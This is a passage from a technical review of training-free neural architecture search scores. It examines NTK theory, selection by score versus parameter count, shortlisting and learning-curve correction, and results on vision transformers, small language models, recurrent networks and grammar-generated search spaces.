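| NASNet | −0.073 | −0.075 | 0.146 | 0.357 |
| AmoebaNet | 0.157 | 0.158 | 0.013 | 0.396 |

The condition number has its sign reversed, so a positive value always supports the theory. On NAS-Bench-101, its tau is 0.094, so it orders only about 55% of pairs correctly. Even on NAS-Bench-201, the scores were unreliable among networks of similar accuracy. Mok and colleagues divided that benchmark into tenths by accuracy and drew 100 networks from each tenth, 20 times. In most tenths, the correlation varied strongly from sample to sample.

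One proposed reason the scores fail is the assumption that the kernel stays constant during training. In five NAS-Bench-201 networks, the kernel's correlation with its initial value dropped rapidly in the first few epochs and then levelled off. It dropped more on the harder datasets.

The kernel clearly changes, but this alone may not explain why the scores fail. If it did, measuring the same scores after the early changes should improve them. Mok and colleagues recomputed them after one, three, five and ten epochs, and none of the three improved steadily on all three datasets. Only label-gradient alignment did, which measures how well the kernel groups images of the same class:

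$$\text{LGA} = \frac{(\Theta - \mu_\Theta)\cdot(L - \mu_L)}{\|\Theta - \mu_\Theta\|\;\|L - \mu_L\|}$$

Here $\Theta$ is the kernel, and $L$ contains 1 for every pair of images with the same label and −1 for every other pair. $\mu_\Theta$ and $\mu_L$ are the means of the entries of $\Theta$ and $L$. Early in training, this alignment rose sharply in accurate networks and hardly changed in poor ones. So the three older scores may fail partly because they ignore the labels.

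Mok and colleagues compare alignment after one epoch of training with NTK scores computed before training. Validation accuracy after the same epoch would be a more demanding baseline and takes no more training. Their result shows that a little training helps, but not that the kernel adds anything to an ordinary short training run.

The survey *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) defends the condition number on the grounds that a search uses it mainly to reject very poor networks, not to find the best one. For that purpose, any measure that correlates positively with performance is good enough, even if a small batch gives only a rough estimate of it. Chen, Gong and colleagues had found a tau of −0.59 between the condition number and accuracy, which is more than enough.

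The argument is reasonable where such a correlation exists, but it is harder to accept in the AmoebaNet space, where tau is 0.013. A small positive correlation also doesn't guarantee that the networks with the worst scores are the ones that fail. Establishing that would require testing those networks directly.

### Newer evidence on the kernel theory

*A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training* (2021) tested whether the kernel changes only in size during training. Simulated training with the initial kernel, scaled up to its final size, still reduced the loss less effectively than training the real network did. The kernel's shape must therefore also change in a way that helps training.

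*Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) tracked the kernel's eigenvectors on standard image datasets. The eigenvectors rotated strongly at first and more slowly later, but the kernel's alignment with the labels barely changed. This fits Mok and colleagues' finding that the kernel changes, but not their explanation that accurate networks benefit because it becomes more aligned with the labels. The two studies use different networks, so both could be right about the networks they tested.

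In *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested the theory under conditions that should favour it. They generated artificial data from an NTK and trained networks with one or two hidden layers of 10,000 units, using a small learning rate. In theory, such a network should make the same predictions as regression with its kernel. Over 50 trials, the networks' mean error was 0.207 with one hidden layer and 0.192 with two, while regression with the matching NTKs had an error of about 0.063 in both cases.

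A kernel that describes wide networks before training also gave about 0.063. Liu and colleagues conclude that the NTK may not adequately describe what training does. But the theory predicts equality only after unlimited training, and they stopped training after 3,000 or 6,000 epochs. The networks may not have finished learning the slowest parts of the function. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the theory's predictions can be misleading at realistic training times than that the theorem is wrong.

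Even where NTK theory applies, the condition number may give too much weight to the kernel's smallest eigenvalue. *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (2026) reports that the squared component of the labels along an eigenvector is roughly proportional to the square of its eigenvalue. If one eigenvalue is a thousandth of another, the labels' squared component along its eigenvector is about a millionth as large.

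The condition number depends on the smallest eigenvalue. If the labels have almost no component along its eigenvector, failing to learn that component barely affects the training error. The same paper uses the alignment between the labels and the eigenvectors to derive a much tighter bound on convergence. According to the paper, the theory covers only wide networks with low learning rates, but is worth studying because this is one of the few settings in which precise analysis is possible. That justifies studying the kernel, but isn't enough reason to expect it to rank finite networks.

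### When the training recipe changes the answer

A score can also seem to fail because the benchmark's single training recipe suits some wirings better than others. Chen, Wu and colleagues point out that benchmarks use one recipe largely because tuning each network separately would take too much computation.

A simple model shows how a shared learning rate can make a good wiring look untrainable. If the loss is a parabola with curvature $c$, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1 - \eta c$, so training diverges when the learning rate $\eta$ exceeds $2/c$. A sparse graph with curvature 10 therefore diverges above a learning rate of 0.2, and a dense one with curvature 74 diverges above about 0.027. The ratio of these curvatures, 7.4, matches the ratio between the learning rates that Chen, Wu and colleagues' rule gives for a ten-node chain and a fully connected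 ten-node graph.

At a learning rate of 0.05, the sparse graph halves its distance from the minimum at every step. The dense graph multiplies its distance by −2.7, so it overshoots further each time. Reducing the rate to 0.0068 makes the dense graph halve its distance too, but after ten steps the sparse graph is still at about half its initial distance, compared with a thousandth at the higher rate. Whichever rate the benchmark uses, one of the graphs looks bad, although both train equally well when each uses the rate that suits it.

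Filter size has a similar effect. For convolutional networks, the rule divides the learning rate by the filter size, so a network with 3×3 filters should use a third of the rate of one with 1×1 filters. NAS-Bench-201 mixes both sizes but trains every cell at the same rate.

To apply the rule, Chen, Wu and colleagues search for the best learning rate on the smallest network, training it for one epoch at each rate. They then calculate the rate for every other network from its graph, which takes much less computation than tuning each one.

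Retraining NAS-Bench-201 networks this way narrowed the gaps in accuracy between them. Smaller gaps make the networks harder for any predictor to rank, because training noise accounts for more of the remaining differences.

The retraining also reordered the best networks, which casts doubt on comparisons of how well the scores rank them. But it doesn't show that the scores would do better on properly trained networks. A score that detects exploding signals might do worse, since some networks it correctly marked as likely to fail would train well with better settings. Testing this would require correlating the scores with the new accuracies. The NAS-Bench-201 networks have batch normalisation, and the choice of training settings could matter much more in randomly wired networks without it.

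A score that detects a mismatch between an architecture and the standard training recipe is useful to someone who will train every candidate with that recipe, since the original benchmark ranking is then the right target. But if the learning rate and initialisation can be adjusted to the graph, the same score may reject good architectures, such as the 812-layer residual networks that AutoInit made trainable.

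## What happens when the scores choose the network

A rank correlation gives every network in a collection equal weight. A search uses only the top of the ranking, and often only the first network. In this invented ranking of ten networks, the score makes one mistake:

| Rank by score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy (%) | 88.0 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 93.7 | 93.5 | 93.2 | 87.1 | 85.0 | 80.2 | 71.0 |
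| Rank by accuracy | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

Spearman's rho is 0.82, but the network with the best score is six percentage points worse than the one ranked second. Training both and keeping the better one would have avoided choosing the worse network.

Scoring more candidates can make the problem worse. Suppose a score ranks networks perfectly except for one in a thousand, which is among the worst but gets a very high score, perhaps because its gradients explode. Rho over the whole collection is still about 0.994. Someone who scores ten random networks has a 1% chance of choosing one of these bad networks, and the chance rises to 95% for someone who scores 3,000.

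An evolutionary search runs into the problem even faster. It creates new candidates by making small changes to the highest-scoring networks found so far. Once it finds a type of network whose scores are too high, it produces more of that type.

### Picking by score alone

To test selection on NAS-Bench-201, Yang and colleagues drew 3,000 random cells, took the one with the highest score, and repeated this five times. The 2023 survey by Li and colleagues contains an older comparison. It seems to choose from the whole benchmark, because the best accuracy it lists is the benchmark's maximum. These are the mean accuracies of the chosen networks on CIFAR-100:

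| Chosen by | 2026 rerun | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| SNIP | 62.4% | 60.0% |
| Zen | 64.9% | 68.1% |
| NASWOT | 68.7% | – |
| MeCo | 69.4% | – |
| AZ-NAS | 70.0% | – |
| GradSign | 70.7% | 60.0% |
| ZiCo | 70.7% | – |
| **Parameter count** | **70.7%** | **71.1%** |
| CoRA-Rank | 71.1% | – |
| Synflow | 71.5% | 62.2% |
| Best available | 73.4% | 73.5% |

The network chosen by gradient norm is 12 percentage points less accurate than the best network and 9 points less accurate than the largest. In the survey, choosing by gradient norm, SNIP, GraSP, GradSign or Fisher gives a network with 60.02% accuracy, presumably the same one each time. Agreement among these five gradient scores was therefore not evidence of a good choice.

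The two studies report very different results for GradSign and Synflow. Synflow's choices also vary within the rerun, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points over the five samples. A single pick is a noisy measurement, so differences of less than a point in this table mean little.

In the rerun, ZiCo, GradSign, SWAP and parameter count have identical means and standard deviations on all three datasets, so they almost certainly all chose the largest network in every sample. ZiCo correlates better with accuracy than parameter count does, but only because it ranks the networks below the top one better, which doesn't help someone who takes only the top network.

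The largest cell in the benchmark has a 3×3 convolution on all six connections. It reaches 71.1% in the survey, so choosing by size alone gives a good network, but one more than two percentage points below the best.

A much higher correlation doesn't reliably improve the choice either. On CIFAR-100, AZ-NAS ranks the whole benchmark far better than parameter count does, yet the networks it selects are no better. Lee and Ham also found a near tie in their own test, 70.8% against 70.6%. AZ-NAS does better on the reduced ImageNet, with 44.9% against 42.8% in the rerun and 45.4% against 41.9% in Lee and Ham's test.

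### Larger search spaces

Choosing the network with the most parameters is less safe in other search spaces than on NAS-Bench-201, where even the largest cell trains well. Lee and Ham drew five samples of 1,000 networks from the AmoebaNet space and took the one with the most parameters from each. The five networks had a mean CIFAR-10 accuracy of 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 37.3 points. Four networks at about 93% and one at 10%, the accuracy of random guessing, would give these figures. The networks chosen by AZ-NAS averaged 93.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points.

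This is a reason to use scores that check trainability. They may add little when every large network trains, but when some don't, they can prevent an occasional very bad choice.

The difference is even larger on ImageNet, in a space of mobile networks that vary in both depth and width. Lee and Ham compare networks limited to roughly 450 million arithmetic operations per image. The network chosen using parameter count reaches 63.5% accuracy, the one chosen using ZiCo reaches 78.1%, and those found using AZ-NAS average 78.6%. Parameter count probably does worse because weights in late layers need little arithmetic, so maximising parameters under a limit on arithmetic puts most of the network's capacity in those layers.

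Li and colleagues ran a similar search with a limit of 600 million operations and found no such collapse:

| Chosen by | ImageNet accuracy | Search cost (GPU hours) |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot search | 74.4% | 200 |
| NTK condition number | 73.6% | 37 |
| GradSign | 73.2% | 9.7 |
| Arithmetic operations | 73.1% | 1.5 |
| Parameter count | 72.9% | 0.03 |
| Zen | 71.8% | 1.6 |
| Gradient norm | 71.5% | 8.9 |
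| Synflow | 70.0% | 8.8 |

One-shot search trains a single large network that contains all the candidates, then evaluates each candidate with the shared weights. Li and colleagues say that training-free search falls less than one point short of one-shot search, but their table shows this only for the NTK condition number. They allowed at most 10,000 search steps, while Lee and Ham's method takes 100,000. A shorter search is less likely to find networks that a score overrates, though the two search spaces also differ.

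Published results from such searches can be hard to repeat. The network published in the Zen-NAS paper reaches 75.9% under a shortened training schedule. When Lee and Ham ran the paper's search code three times, the resulting networks averaged only 72.5% under the same schedule, despite a somewhat larger arithmetic budget. Lee and Ham had the same difficulty with ZiCo. A paper's best network may therefore depend a good deal on luck in the search.

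Random choice is a useful baseline in large spaces. Yang and colleagues scored 100,000 cells from the DARTS space and trained the chosen ones from scratch with five seeds each. The cell chosen by AZ-NAS had an error of 3.11% on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.09% for a cell chosen at random. Most DARTS cells train well, so choosing by score can improve little on choosing at random.

### Discarding networks instead of choosing them

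Chen and colleagues use effective depth and effective width to discard networks before a search, because extreme values of either tend to go with low accuracy. Their filter has three steps:

1. Find the smallest and largest effective depth in the search space, and take the midpoint.
2. Keep only architectures whose depth is within a quarter of the full range on either side of the midpoint.
3. Apply the same rule to effective width.

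On NAS-Bench-201, the filter keeps networks with depths from 0.9 to 2.3 and widths from 1.3 to 3.1. Of the three small graphs discussed earlier, it keeps the parallel and mixed graphs and discards the chain, which has a depth of 3 and a width of 1/3.

It also discards the cell made only of copies, which has an effective depth of zero. This matters in practice because ENAS and DARTS, two well-known search methods that use training, ended with 54.30% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the same as that cell.

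Chen and colleagues added the filter to three existing searches and ran each three times:

| Search | Time without filter | Time with filter | Saving | CIFAR-100 accuracy, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASWOT | 30 s | 18 s | 40.2% | 69.5% → 69.9% |
| TE-NAS | 1,558 s | 1,077 s | 30.9% | 71.2% → 71.3% |
| FP-NAS | 4,837 s | 2,612 s | 46.0% | 64.7% → 70.8% |

The filter saves NASWOT only 12 seconds. FP-NAS, which trains during the search, benefits more. On CIFAR-10, its mean accuracy rose from 77.4% to 93.3%, and the standard deviation between runs fell from 16.6 points to 0.3. The filter seems to have removed the networks responsible for its worst runs.

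For the two training-free searches, the changes in accuracy are within the noise. NASWOT's accuracy also stayed between 69.5% and 70.0% when the filter kept a wider or narrower range. In the DARTS space, the filter reduced TE-NAS's ImageNet error from 24.5% to 24.2%, but the chosen network also had 6.1 million parameters instead of 5.4 million.

The rule would need changing for random graphs like those of Xie and colleagues, because effective width depends on the number of paths, which grows exponentially with density. If each connection counts as one convolution, a typical 32-node ER(0.2) graph has an effective width of about 8, an ER(0.3) graph about 100 and an ER(0.4) graph about 1,000. In a space that runs from ER(0.2) to ER(0.4), the filter would keep only widths from about 260 to 760. It would discard the typical ER(0.3) graph, although its density is exactly in the middle. Applying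 the rule to the logarithm of the width would avoid this.

### Training a shortlist

A simple remedy for the problem in the invented ranking is to use the score to make a shortlist, then train the shortlisted networks to choose among them. Yang and colleagues tried this on NAS-Bench-201 with CoRA-Rank, their combination of five existing measurements. They trained each of the highest-ranked cells for 12 epochs instead of 200 and chose the most accurate.

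On CIFAR-100, the cell ranked first by the scores reaches 71.2% accuracy. The shortlist method finds one that reaches 72.4% with a budget of 1,200 epochs, and one that reaches 73.2% with 2,400 epochs, which equals only 12 full training runs. With the same number of epochs, successive halving, which starts with many random networks and repeatedly drops the less accurate ones, reaches 72.0%. So picking candidates by score works better than sampling them at random, and a short training run is a better way to select among those candidates than the scores are.

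Twelve epochs are too few to sort a much longer shortlist, and the results stopped improving steadily as the budget grew.

### Correcting the ranking with early learning curves

Yang and colleagues' CoRA-Refine corrects the training-free ranking of NAS-Bench-201 as follows:

1. Choose 1,000 cells spread evenly over the training-free ranking and train each for 30 epochs.
2. Extend each validation curve to estimate how the cell would rank among the others after full training.
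3. Subtract the cell's training-free rank from this estimate. The difference shows how far the scores underrated or overrated it.
4. Fit a collection of decision trees that predicts this error from the cell's operations, its wiring and a few of its scores.
5. Add half of the predicted error to the training-free rank of every cell in the benchmark.
6. Average each cell's result with those of cells that differ from it in one operation, giving the neighbours a weight of 30%.

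These are the mean accuracies of the selected cells:

| Dataset | Scores alone (CoRA-Rank) | With early training (CoRA-Refine) | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.5% | 94.2% | 94.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.1% | 73.3% | 73.4% |
| Reduced ImageNet | 44.2% | 46.3% | 47.3% |

On CIFAR-100, the second stage closes almost the entire gap to the best network. It takes about 1% of the computation needed to train all 15,625 cells, equivalent to 150 full training runs. The shortlist method reached nearly the same accuracy with far less computation.

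Any method that used that much training would get some of the gain. In experiments by Touayouch and colleagues, the best of 200 fully trained random cells was on average about 1.2 points below the benchmark's best on CIFAR-100. Choosing by the scores alone leaves a gap of 2.3 points.

The learning curves do contribute information. When Yang and colleagues shuffled them in the DARTS space so that each belonged to the wrong network, the improvement in correlation disappeared. The cell CoRA-Refine chose had an error of 2.81%, clearly lower than the 3.09% of a random DARTS cell. However, the five seeds all retrain the same chosen cell, so the results show that this cell is better but not that another search would do as well.

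CoRA-Refine also provides a real example of a high correlation with a poor first choice. Its largest gain in rho is in the NATS-Bench size space, but on CIFAR-100 the network it ranks first reaches only 67.6%, compared with 70.1% for the network ranked first by the scores alone. Yang and colleagues trace the mistake to a single misleading learning curve. They recommend briefly training a shortlist before the final choice, which gives 70.2% here.

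### Learning from scores and wiring together

ZAPS, the method from Touayouch and colleagues, feeds score ranks and a description of the architecture into a predictor. It fully trains up to 200 networks. The first 50 are a varied sample, half from the 30% of networks that the scores rank highest and half from anywhere in the search space.

ZAPS then fits three boosted-tree models to the results. It next trains the 75 networks with the highest predicted accuracy plus a bonus for disagreement between the three models' predictions, so that some of the training goes to networks whose accuracy is uncertain. It then refits the models and chooses the last 75.

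Touayouch and colleagues measured how many of the 100 most accurate NAS-Bench-201 cells were among the 200 trained, and how far the best trained cell fell short of the benchmark's best, as a percentage of its accuracy:

| How the 200 networks were chosen | CIFAR-10: share of top 100 | CIFAR-10: shortfall | CIFAR-100: share of top 100 | CIFAR-100: shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.4% | 0.66% | 1.4% | 1.66% |
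| Highest NASWOT | 0% | 0.91% | 7% | 1.50% |
| Highest Synflow | 22% | 0.00% | 36% | 0.03% |
| BANANAS | 34.7% | 0.06% | 48.0% | 0.03% |
| ZAPS | 52.3% | 0.05% | 65.8% | 0.02% |

BANANAS is an older method that learns only from the architecture's description. On CIFAR-10, ZAPS finds about 50% more of the top cells than BANANAS and more than twice as many as Synflow. Its results also varied less than those of BANANAS over 200 repetitions.

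Most people searching for an architecture need only one good network, and the advantage disappears for that purpose. The 200 cells with the highest Synflow scores include the best cell on CIFAR-10 and one almost as good as the best on CIFAR-100. But in the 2023 survey, the cell that Synflow ranked first reached only 62.2% accuracy on CIFAR-100. Synflow is therefore good for making a shortlist on this benchmark, but relying on it for the final choice is risky. NASWOT's shortlist on CIFAR-10 was worse than a random one, and without trained networks a user wouldn't know which of the two scores to prefer.

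Touayouch and colleagues removed parts of the predictor's input to find out what it learns from. ZAPS found 47.8% of the top cells on CIFAR-10 with only the scores, and 31.1% with only the architecture's description. The scores therefore matter more here than the wiring, but the description adds information the scores lack. All three versions still used scores to choose the first 50 networks, so even the 31.1% depends partly on them.

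The gain is larger on NAS-Bench-101, where the wiring is less constrained. In a pool of 9,781 networks, ZAPS found 31.5% of the top 100 after training 200 networks and 63.0% after training 500. The best competing method, TPE, which models good and bad choices separately, found 18.4% and 37.0%. This is encouraging for irregular networks because most single scores are poor at identifying the best networks on this benchmark.

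ZAPS initially chooses its six scores using the accuracies of the whole benchmark, which a real search wouldn't have. This turned out to matter little, since ZAPS still found 62.0% of the top cells on CIFAR-100 using scores chosen on CIFAR-10.

### Searches guided by language models

In some of these searches, a language model proposes new architectures and gets quick feedback from a training-free score. *LLME-NAS*, as described in *Bi-EZP*, uses a language model to adjust the objective of an evolutionary search based on the search's history. A language model that revises its proposals to raise a score could drift towards networks that the score overrates, just as an evolutionary search does.

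*Bi-EZP* (August 2026) uses the language model to write the score itself. In its experiments, GLM-4.7-Flash writes short programs that combine NASWOT, MeCo and variants of SNIP and ZiCo. Each program comes with adjustable constants and their permitted ranges. A numerical optimiser tunes the constants on 800 benchmark networks with known accuracies, and *Bi-EZP* measures how well the program ranks 200 others.

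The search keeps the 20 best programs. The language model then combines or modifies them to produce 20 more, for up to 20 rounds. It receives the code of the programs selected as parents but not their results, so performance influences the new programs only through the selection of parents.

Tuning a program's constants separately from writing the program makes comparisons between formulas fairer, because a good formula can look bad with poor constants. On CIFAR-10 in NAS-Bench-201, the final program reaches a Kendall's tau of 0.809. An earlier method, which uses the same four scores but only tunes the constants of a fixed type of formula, reaches 0.782. The improvement is modest, and how much of it comes from the language model is unknown, because no simpler program generator was tested under the same conditions.

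Once the program is fixed, it can score new networks without training them, and *Bi-EZP* uses it to rank candidates in the DARTS space. But finding the program requires the accuracies of 1,000 trained networks on NAS-Bench-201, five times as many as ZAPS uses, and 100 in the DARTS space. Training that many networks is worthwhile only if the program also works on later problems. A program fitted to CIFAR-10 accuracies has a tau of 0.731 on the reduced ImageNet, compared with 0.775 for one fitted there and 0.710 for AZ-NAS, which needs no fitting.

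## Results on transformers, recurrent networks and open-ended search spaces

Nearly all the correlations so far come from small convolutional networks that classify images. These networks share batch normalisation, ReLU and a fixed outer frame, and a score may work only because of something they share. Transformers and recurrent networks lack some of these features, and networks in a few recent search spaces need not have any of them.

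### Vision transformers

A transformer divides its input into tokens, which are pieces of words or patches of an image. In an attention head, linear maps turn each token into a query, a key and a value. With these collected in the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the head computes

$$\text{softmax}\Big(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\Big)\,V$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. The softmax function turns each row into positive weights that add up to 1, so each token receives a weighted average of all the values. A small fully connected network, the feed-forward module, then processes each token separately.

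Synflow's justification as a sum over paths doesn't cover attention, because attention multiplies two signals, the queries and the keys. Yang and colleagues found that Synflow gives no finite score on the attention blocks of vision transformers, and left it out of their combined ranking there. They don't give the cause, but it may be numerical overflow, because using the weights' absolute values stops signals from cancelling, and attention then multiplies two large signals.

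Scores based on ReLU patterns also need changes for transformers, many of which use GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU that gives small negative outputs where ReLU gives zeros. Peng and colleagues therefore record the sign of each output instead of whether it is zero.

Casarin and colleagues trained 2,000 vision transformers from the AutoFormer search space on each of six tasks. Many scores struggled to beat parameter count, but they report that L-SWAG, which multiplies a gradient score by a count of activation patterns, did beat it. Yang and colleagues got a less favourable result with 200 AutoFormer networks from another benchmark, ViT-Bench-101. They had to rebuild L-SWAG from its description because they found no public code, and they let it use its best range of layers. These are the values of Spearman's rho:

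| Training data | Parameter count | Jacobian covariance | L-SWAG | CoRA-Rank | AZ-NAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.472 | 0.434 | 0.451 | 0.328 | 0.142 |
| CIFAR-100, distilled | 0.619 | 0.545 | 0.371 | 0.889 | 0.755 |
| Flowers | 0.451 | 0.383 | 0.480 | 0.256 | 0.086 |
| Flowers, distilled | 0.855 | 0.810 | 0.764 | 0.669 | 0.347 |
| Chaoyang | 0.060 | 0.115 | 0.116 | 0.090 | 0.029 |
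| Chaoyang, distilled | 0.429 | 0.415 | 0.363 | 0.323 | 0.195 |
| ImageNet | 0.225 | 0.217 | 0.219 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| **Mean** | **0.445** | **0.417** | **0.395** | **0.365** | **0.222** |

Parameter count has the highest mean correlation, and L-SWAG beats it in only two of the seven rows. With 200 networks, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.07, so the gap between parameter count and L-SWAG is small. AZ-NAS, one of the best scores on convolutional networks, has half the mean correlation of parameter count.

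In the distilled rows, the networks were trained to imitate a stronger network in addition to predicting the labels. The two CIFAR-100 rows use the same images and presumably the same networks, so each score should rank the networks the same way in both. But CoRA-Rank's correlation with accuracy rises from 0.33 to 0.89, while L-SWAG's falls from 0.45 to 0.37. The training method must have changed the networks' order by accuracy, and a score computed before training can't match both orders.

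The networks' accuracies are also very close together. Casarin and colleagues note that AutoFormer networks typically finish within 2% of the best accuracy, so even a random choice does well. Yang and colleagues found that early training curves didn't improve the ranking on ViT-Bench-101 either, and attributed this to the same narrow spread.

### Small language models

In *Training-free Neural Architecture Search for RNNs and Transformers*, Serianni and Kalita (2023) tested scores on small variants of BERT, a transformer that reads text. In their search space, FlexiBERT, each layer has 48 possible designs, which differ in how they mix tokens, the number of heads and the feed-forward module. A network has two or four layers and one of two widths, so there are about 10.6 million architectures.

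One study trained 500 random architectures on web text for 100,000 steps, then fine-tuned and tested them on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Parameter count had a Kendall's tau of 0.44 with the GLUE score. The best training-free score, attention confidence, measures how strongly each attention head concentrates on a single token. Its tau was 0.49 when summed over features but only about 0.3 after correcting for the number of features, so much of its success came from network size.

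Peng and colleagues later compared more scores on the same 500 networks:

| Score | Spearman's rho with GLUE score |
|---|---|
| SWAP | 0.711 |
| Attention confidence | 0.666 |
| **Parameter count** | **0.653** |
| **Arithmetic operations** | **0.652** |
| Synaptic saliency (weight times gradient) | 0.177 |
| Synaptic diversity | 0.169 |
| NASWOT | 0.031 |
| Jacobian score | 0.016 |

SWAP predicts modestly better than parameter count, and the difference is probably larger than the sampling error. SWAP favours large networks, so it is unclear how much of this advantage is independent of size. It predicted poorly on one GLUE task, RTE. Peng and colleagues point out that RTE is small and that the networks rank differently on it than on the other tasks, so no single ranking could match them all.

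Synaptic diversity has a low correlation despite its theoretical basis. Attention averages tokens, so many attention layers in a row can make all tokens nearly identical, much as a deep network in the ordered phase makes all inputs alike. Synaptic diversity is meant to detect this collapse, but FlexiBERT networks have at most four layers, which may be too few for the collapse to matter.

Serianni and Kalita suggest that size is the dominant predictor because transformer search spaces fix the wiring. Attention and feed-forward modules alternate in a straight line, and only their type and size vary, so these results provide little evidence about irregular wiring. Both studies also use the same 500 networks, so they amount to one test. The networks are tiny by current standards and don't generate text.

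### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time and carries forward a hidden state, a vector that summarises what it has read. NAS-Bench-NLP contains 14,322 such networks trained as language models on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text. Each network stacks three copies of one cell. The cell is a DAG whose operations and connections both vary between networks, so the benchmark is more relevant to random wiring than the transformer spaces are.

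Serianni and Kalita used only 8,795 of the networks. They discarded those that hadn't completed training and those whose scores they couldn't compute. This removed 39% of the benchmark, including the failures that a trainability score should be best at detecting.

Among the remaining networks, parameter count had no correlation with test loss. The existing scores reached a tau of at most 0.28. Serianni and Kalita's own score, hidden covariance, reached 0.37, which means it ordered just over two thirds of pairs correctly. It takes the hidden states for $N$ inputs, computes the correlations between them, and combines the eigenvalues $\lambda_n$ of the correlation matrix:

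$$S = -\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(\log(\lambda_n + k) + \frac{1}{\lambda_n + k}\Big), \qquad k = 10^{-5}$$

For two inputs with correlation $c$, the eigenvalues are $1 + c$ and $1 - c$. The score is −2 if $c = 0$, −8.9 if $c = 0.9$ and −96 if $c = 0.99$, so a single pair of nearly identical hidden states can make it very low. Signal propagation theory describes how almost the same correlation changes from layer to layer. The result therefore modestly supports the idea that similarity at initialisation matters in irregular networks, even where size doesn't predict performance.

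Yang and colleagues also got weak results on NAS-Bench-NLP. Their best single score, Jacobian covariance, had a rho of 0.31. They tried five different implementations but couldn't reproduce an earlier published value of 0.56. CoRA-Rank reached only 0.27. They had to leave out its two AZ-NAS components, which need feature maps and aren't defined for recurrent networks.

Training noise can't explain this, because validation loss after only eight epochs predicts the networks' final ranking with a rho of about 0.92.

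Adding some training through CoRA-Refine still didn't reliably help. Its corrections depend on a description of each architecture, which here was a count of the cell's operations. A model trained on that count predicted performance with a rho of only 0.25. The count ignores how the operations are connected, so a description that includes the wiring might do better.

### Generating architectures from a grammar

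The networks in the benchmarks above are built from a designer's list of cells or layers. A context-free grammar instead generates whole networks by repeatedly replacing symbols according to fixed rules. *Construction of Hierarchical Neural Architecture Search Spaces based on Context-free Grammars* (Schrodi, Stoll and colleagues, 2022) introduced this approach and used it to build a much larger version of NAS-Bench-201 in which the contents of the convolutional blocks can also vary.

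Ericsson, Espinosa and colleagues (2024), in *einspace*, went further and started from basic operations. Their grammar can replace a module M in four ways:

- with two modules, one after the other;
- with a branching step, a module on each branch and a merging step, which adds, concatenates or matrix-multiplies the results;
- with a reshaping step, a module and a second reshaping step;
- with a single operation: identity, linear layer, normalisation, ReLU, softmax or position encoding.

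A convolutional block with a skip connection, for example, begins with the branching rule. One branch becomes an identity, and the other becomes a sequence of a convolution, a normalisation and a ReLU. The convolution cuts the image into patches, applies a linear layer to each patch and reassembles the image. Adding the two branches completes the block. The same rules can build attention, so the space contains ResNets and transformers as well as networks that resemble neither.

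Many random combinations would be invalid, such as those that add two arrays of different shapes. The sampler therefore tracks the shape of the data, allows only rules that fit, and goes back a step if none do. Every network it produces can run, though some may be unable to learn.

*Searching for Autoregressive Neural Architectures from Fundamental Operations* (Woehrle, Ericsson and colleagues, 2026) extends the grammar to models that predict the next token in a sequence. Such a model must not have access to the tokens it has to predict. The sampler therefore also tracks which values contain information from later in the sequence, and each operation either masks those values or marks its output as containing later information.

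### What random samples lack

In einspace, a module becomes a single operation with probability 0.32, and each of the other three rules has a probability of about 0.227. A module then produces 0.98 new modules on average, just below the threshold of 1 at which networks could grow without end. Random networks therefore vary greatly in size. They average about 80 modules, but many have only a handful.

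The same probabilities show how often a network has no linear layer. Let $x$ be the chance that a module contains none. Ignoring the restrictions on shapes,

$$x = 0.32\cdot\frac{5}{6} + 0.227\Big(x^2 + \frac{x^2 + 2x}{3} + x\Big)$$

The first term covers modules that become one of the five other operations. The bracketed terms cover sequences, branches and reshaping. A two-way branch contains two different modules, while four-way and eight-way branches repeat one module. The solution is $x \approx 0.61$, and the chance for a whole network is about 50%.

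About half of all random networks have no linear layer outside the fixed output module. Normalisation and ReLU are as likely as linear layers, so each is also missing from about half. Among networks with a linear layer, roughly 36% have no normalisation. Plain skip connections are rarer, since only about one branching module in 170 copies its input, leaves one copy unchanged and adds the branches together.

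This search space is far closer to arbitrary wiring than the networks of Xie and colleagues, which have batch normalisation at every node. Ericsson and colleagues trained random samples on eight classification tasks, from images to chess positions. Mean accuracy was 26.3%, compared with 72.6% for a ResNet-18. Taking the best of many random samples raised the mean to 59.8%, whereas random search in the DARTS space reaches 80.4% on the same tasks.

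On AddNIST, an image task on which the ResNet-18 reaches 93.4% accuracy, the randomly sampled networks averaged 10.1%. At most about a fifth of them can have exceeded 50%, because a larger share would push the average above 10.1% even if all the others scored zero. The average doesn't show how many networks failed completely.

These failures have at least two causes. A network without a linear layer can represent very little, even if signals propagate through it well. A network with many linear layers but no normalisation or skip connections may be expressive enough, but still fail because its signals explode or vanish. Signal propagation theory applies only to the second kind of failure, and accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two.

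### Scores and predictors on grammar-based spaces

Schrodi and colleagues measured Kendall's tau for several training-free scores on their enlarged NAS-Bench-201, using five datasets. Simple baselines often did better than the training-free scores. NASWOT did best among the training-free scores, which surprised them because it assumes ReLU and their space allows other activation functions. The networks came from their earlier search runs, so the sample probably contains fewer failures than a random one would. This makes the networks harder to rank and the results weak evidence of whether the scores can detect networks that can't train.

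Many scores have a more basic problem in einspace, because some networks lack the components the scores depend on. Half of random einspace networks have no ReLU, so NASWOT has no units to record. If a network has no linear layer, its gradient norm comes mostly from the output module. Someone using these scores would first have to decide how to rank such networks.

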